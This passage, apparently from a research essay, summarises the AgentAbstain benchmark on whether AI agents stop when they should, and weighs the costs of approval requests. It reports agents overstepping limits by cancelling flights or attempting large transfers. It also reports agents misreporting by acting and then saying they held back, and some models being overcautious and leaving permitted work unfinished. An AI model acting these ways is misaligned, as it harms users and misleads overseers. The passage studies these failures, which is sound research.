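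The same problem could discourage agents from asking questions. Suppose an evaluator can see whether an agent fixed a login error but not which volume it deleted. A run that stops to ask will look unfinished, while one that deletes a live database may look successful. Enough such feedback would teach an agent to act without asking, even if every evaluator would have wanted it to ask.

### Whether agents hold back

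Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recognise when they should not act in *AgentAbstain*. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that gives it a reason to stop. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In the changed task, the file is labelled 2024, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

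To pass the second task, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without taking the action first. Stopping silently doesn't count. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The test is broader than the clarifying-question benchmarks for coding agents because it also covers broken tools, conflicting records and dangers that appear halfway through the work.

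The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. A model that completed the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the second. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but progress on ordinary tasks would not guarantee this.

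The most worrying result is that models were no more likely to stop correctly when a mistake would change something. About half of the tasks required the agent to make a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while the rest required it only to provide information. Models stopped correctly on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. This strongly supports having rules outside the model, which can treat a deletion differently from a search even if the model does not.

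The tasks in which agents should have stopped ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then said that it had held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to check for damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

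In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had received that reason in a tool's output. Like the coding agents that submitted work despite signs that it had failed, these agents had the information they needed without a person supplying it, but did not act on it. A rule that forces a pause before an irreversible step would give someone else a chance to notice the reason to stop.

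### The cost of too many requests

A company could avoid most such accidents by requiring approval for every action, but each request takes time. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, three of them irreversible. If each request subtracts 0.1 points, asking about every action subtracts 30 points a day, while asking about only the three irreversible ones subtracts 0.3.

Liu and colleagues show why caution needs to be selective. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.0% of cases, far more often than most models, but passed only 76.5% of the tasks where it should have gone ahead. Gemini 3 Flash stopped correctly in only 43.6% of cases but passed 91.7% of those tasks. Opus may have failed some of them because it had trouble with the task rather than because it was too cautious, but either way a user would be left with unfinished work.

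A larger problem may be that people stop reading the requests, much as tired planners reportedly accepted the last forecasts in a meeting. In the deletion example, if the chance that the database is live is 1 in 1,000, asking a perfectly attentive approver is worth 0.899 points on average. If she mistakenly approves half of the dangerous requests, the figure falls to 0.399. If she approves everything, it is −0.101, slightly worse than not asking. Asking is better than acting at once as long as she catches more than about one in ten of the dangerous requests. But if 297 routine requests a day make her miss more of the three that matter, they make the company less safe as well as slower.
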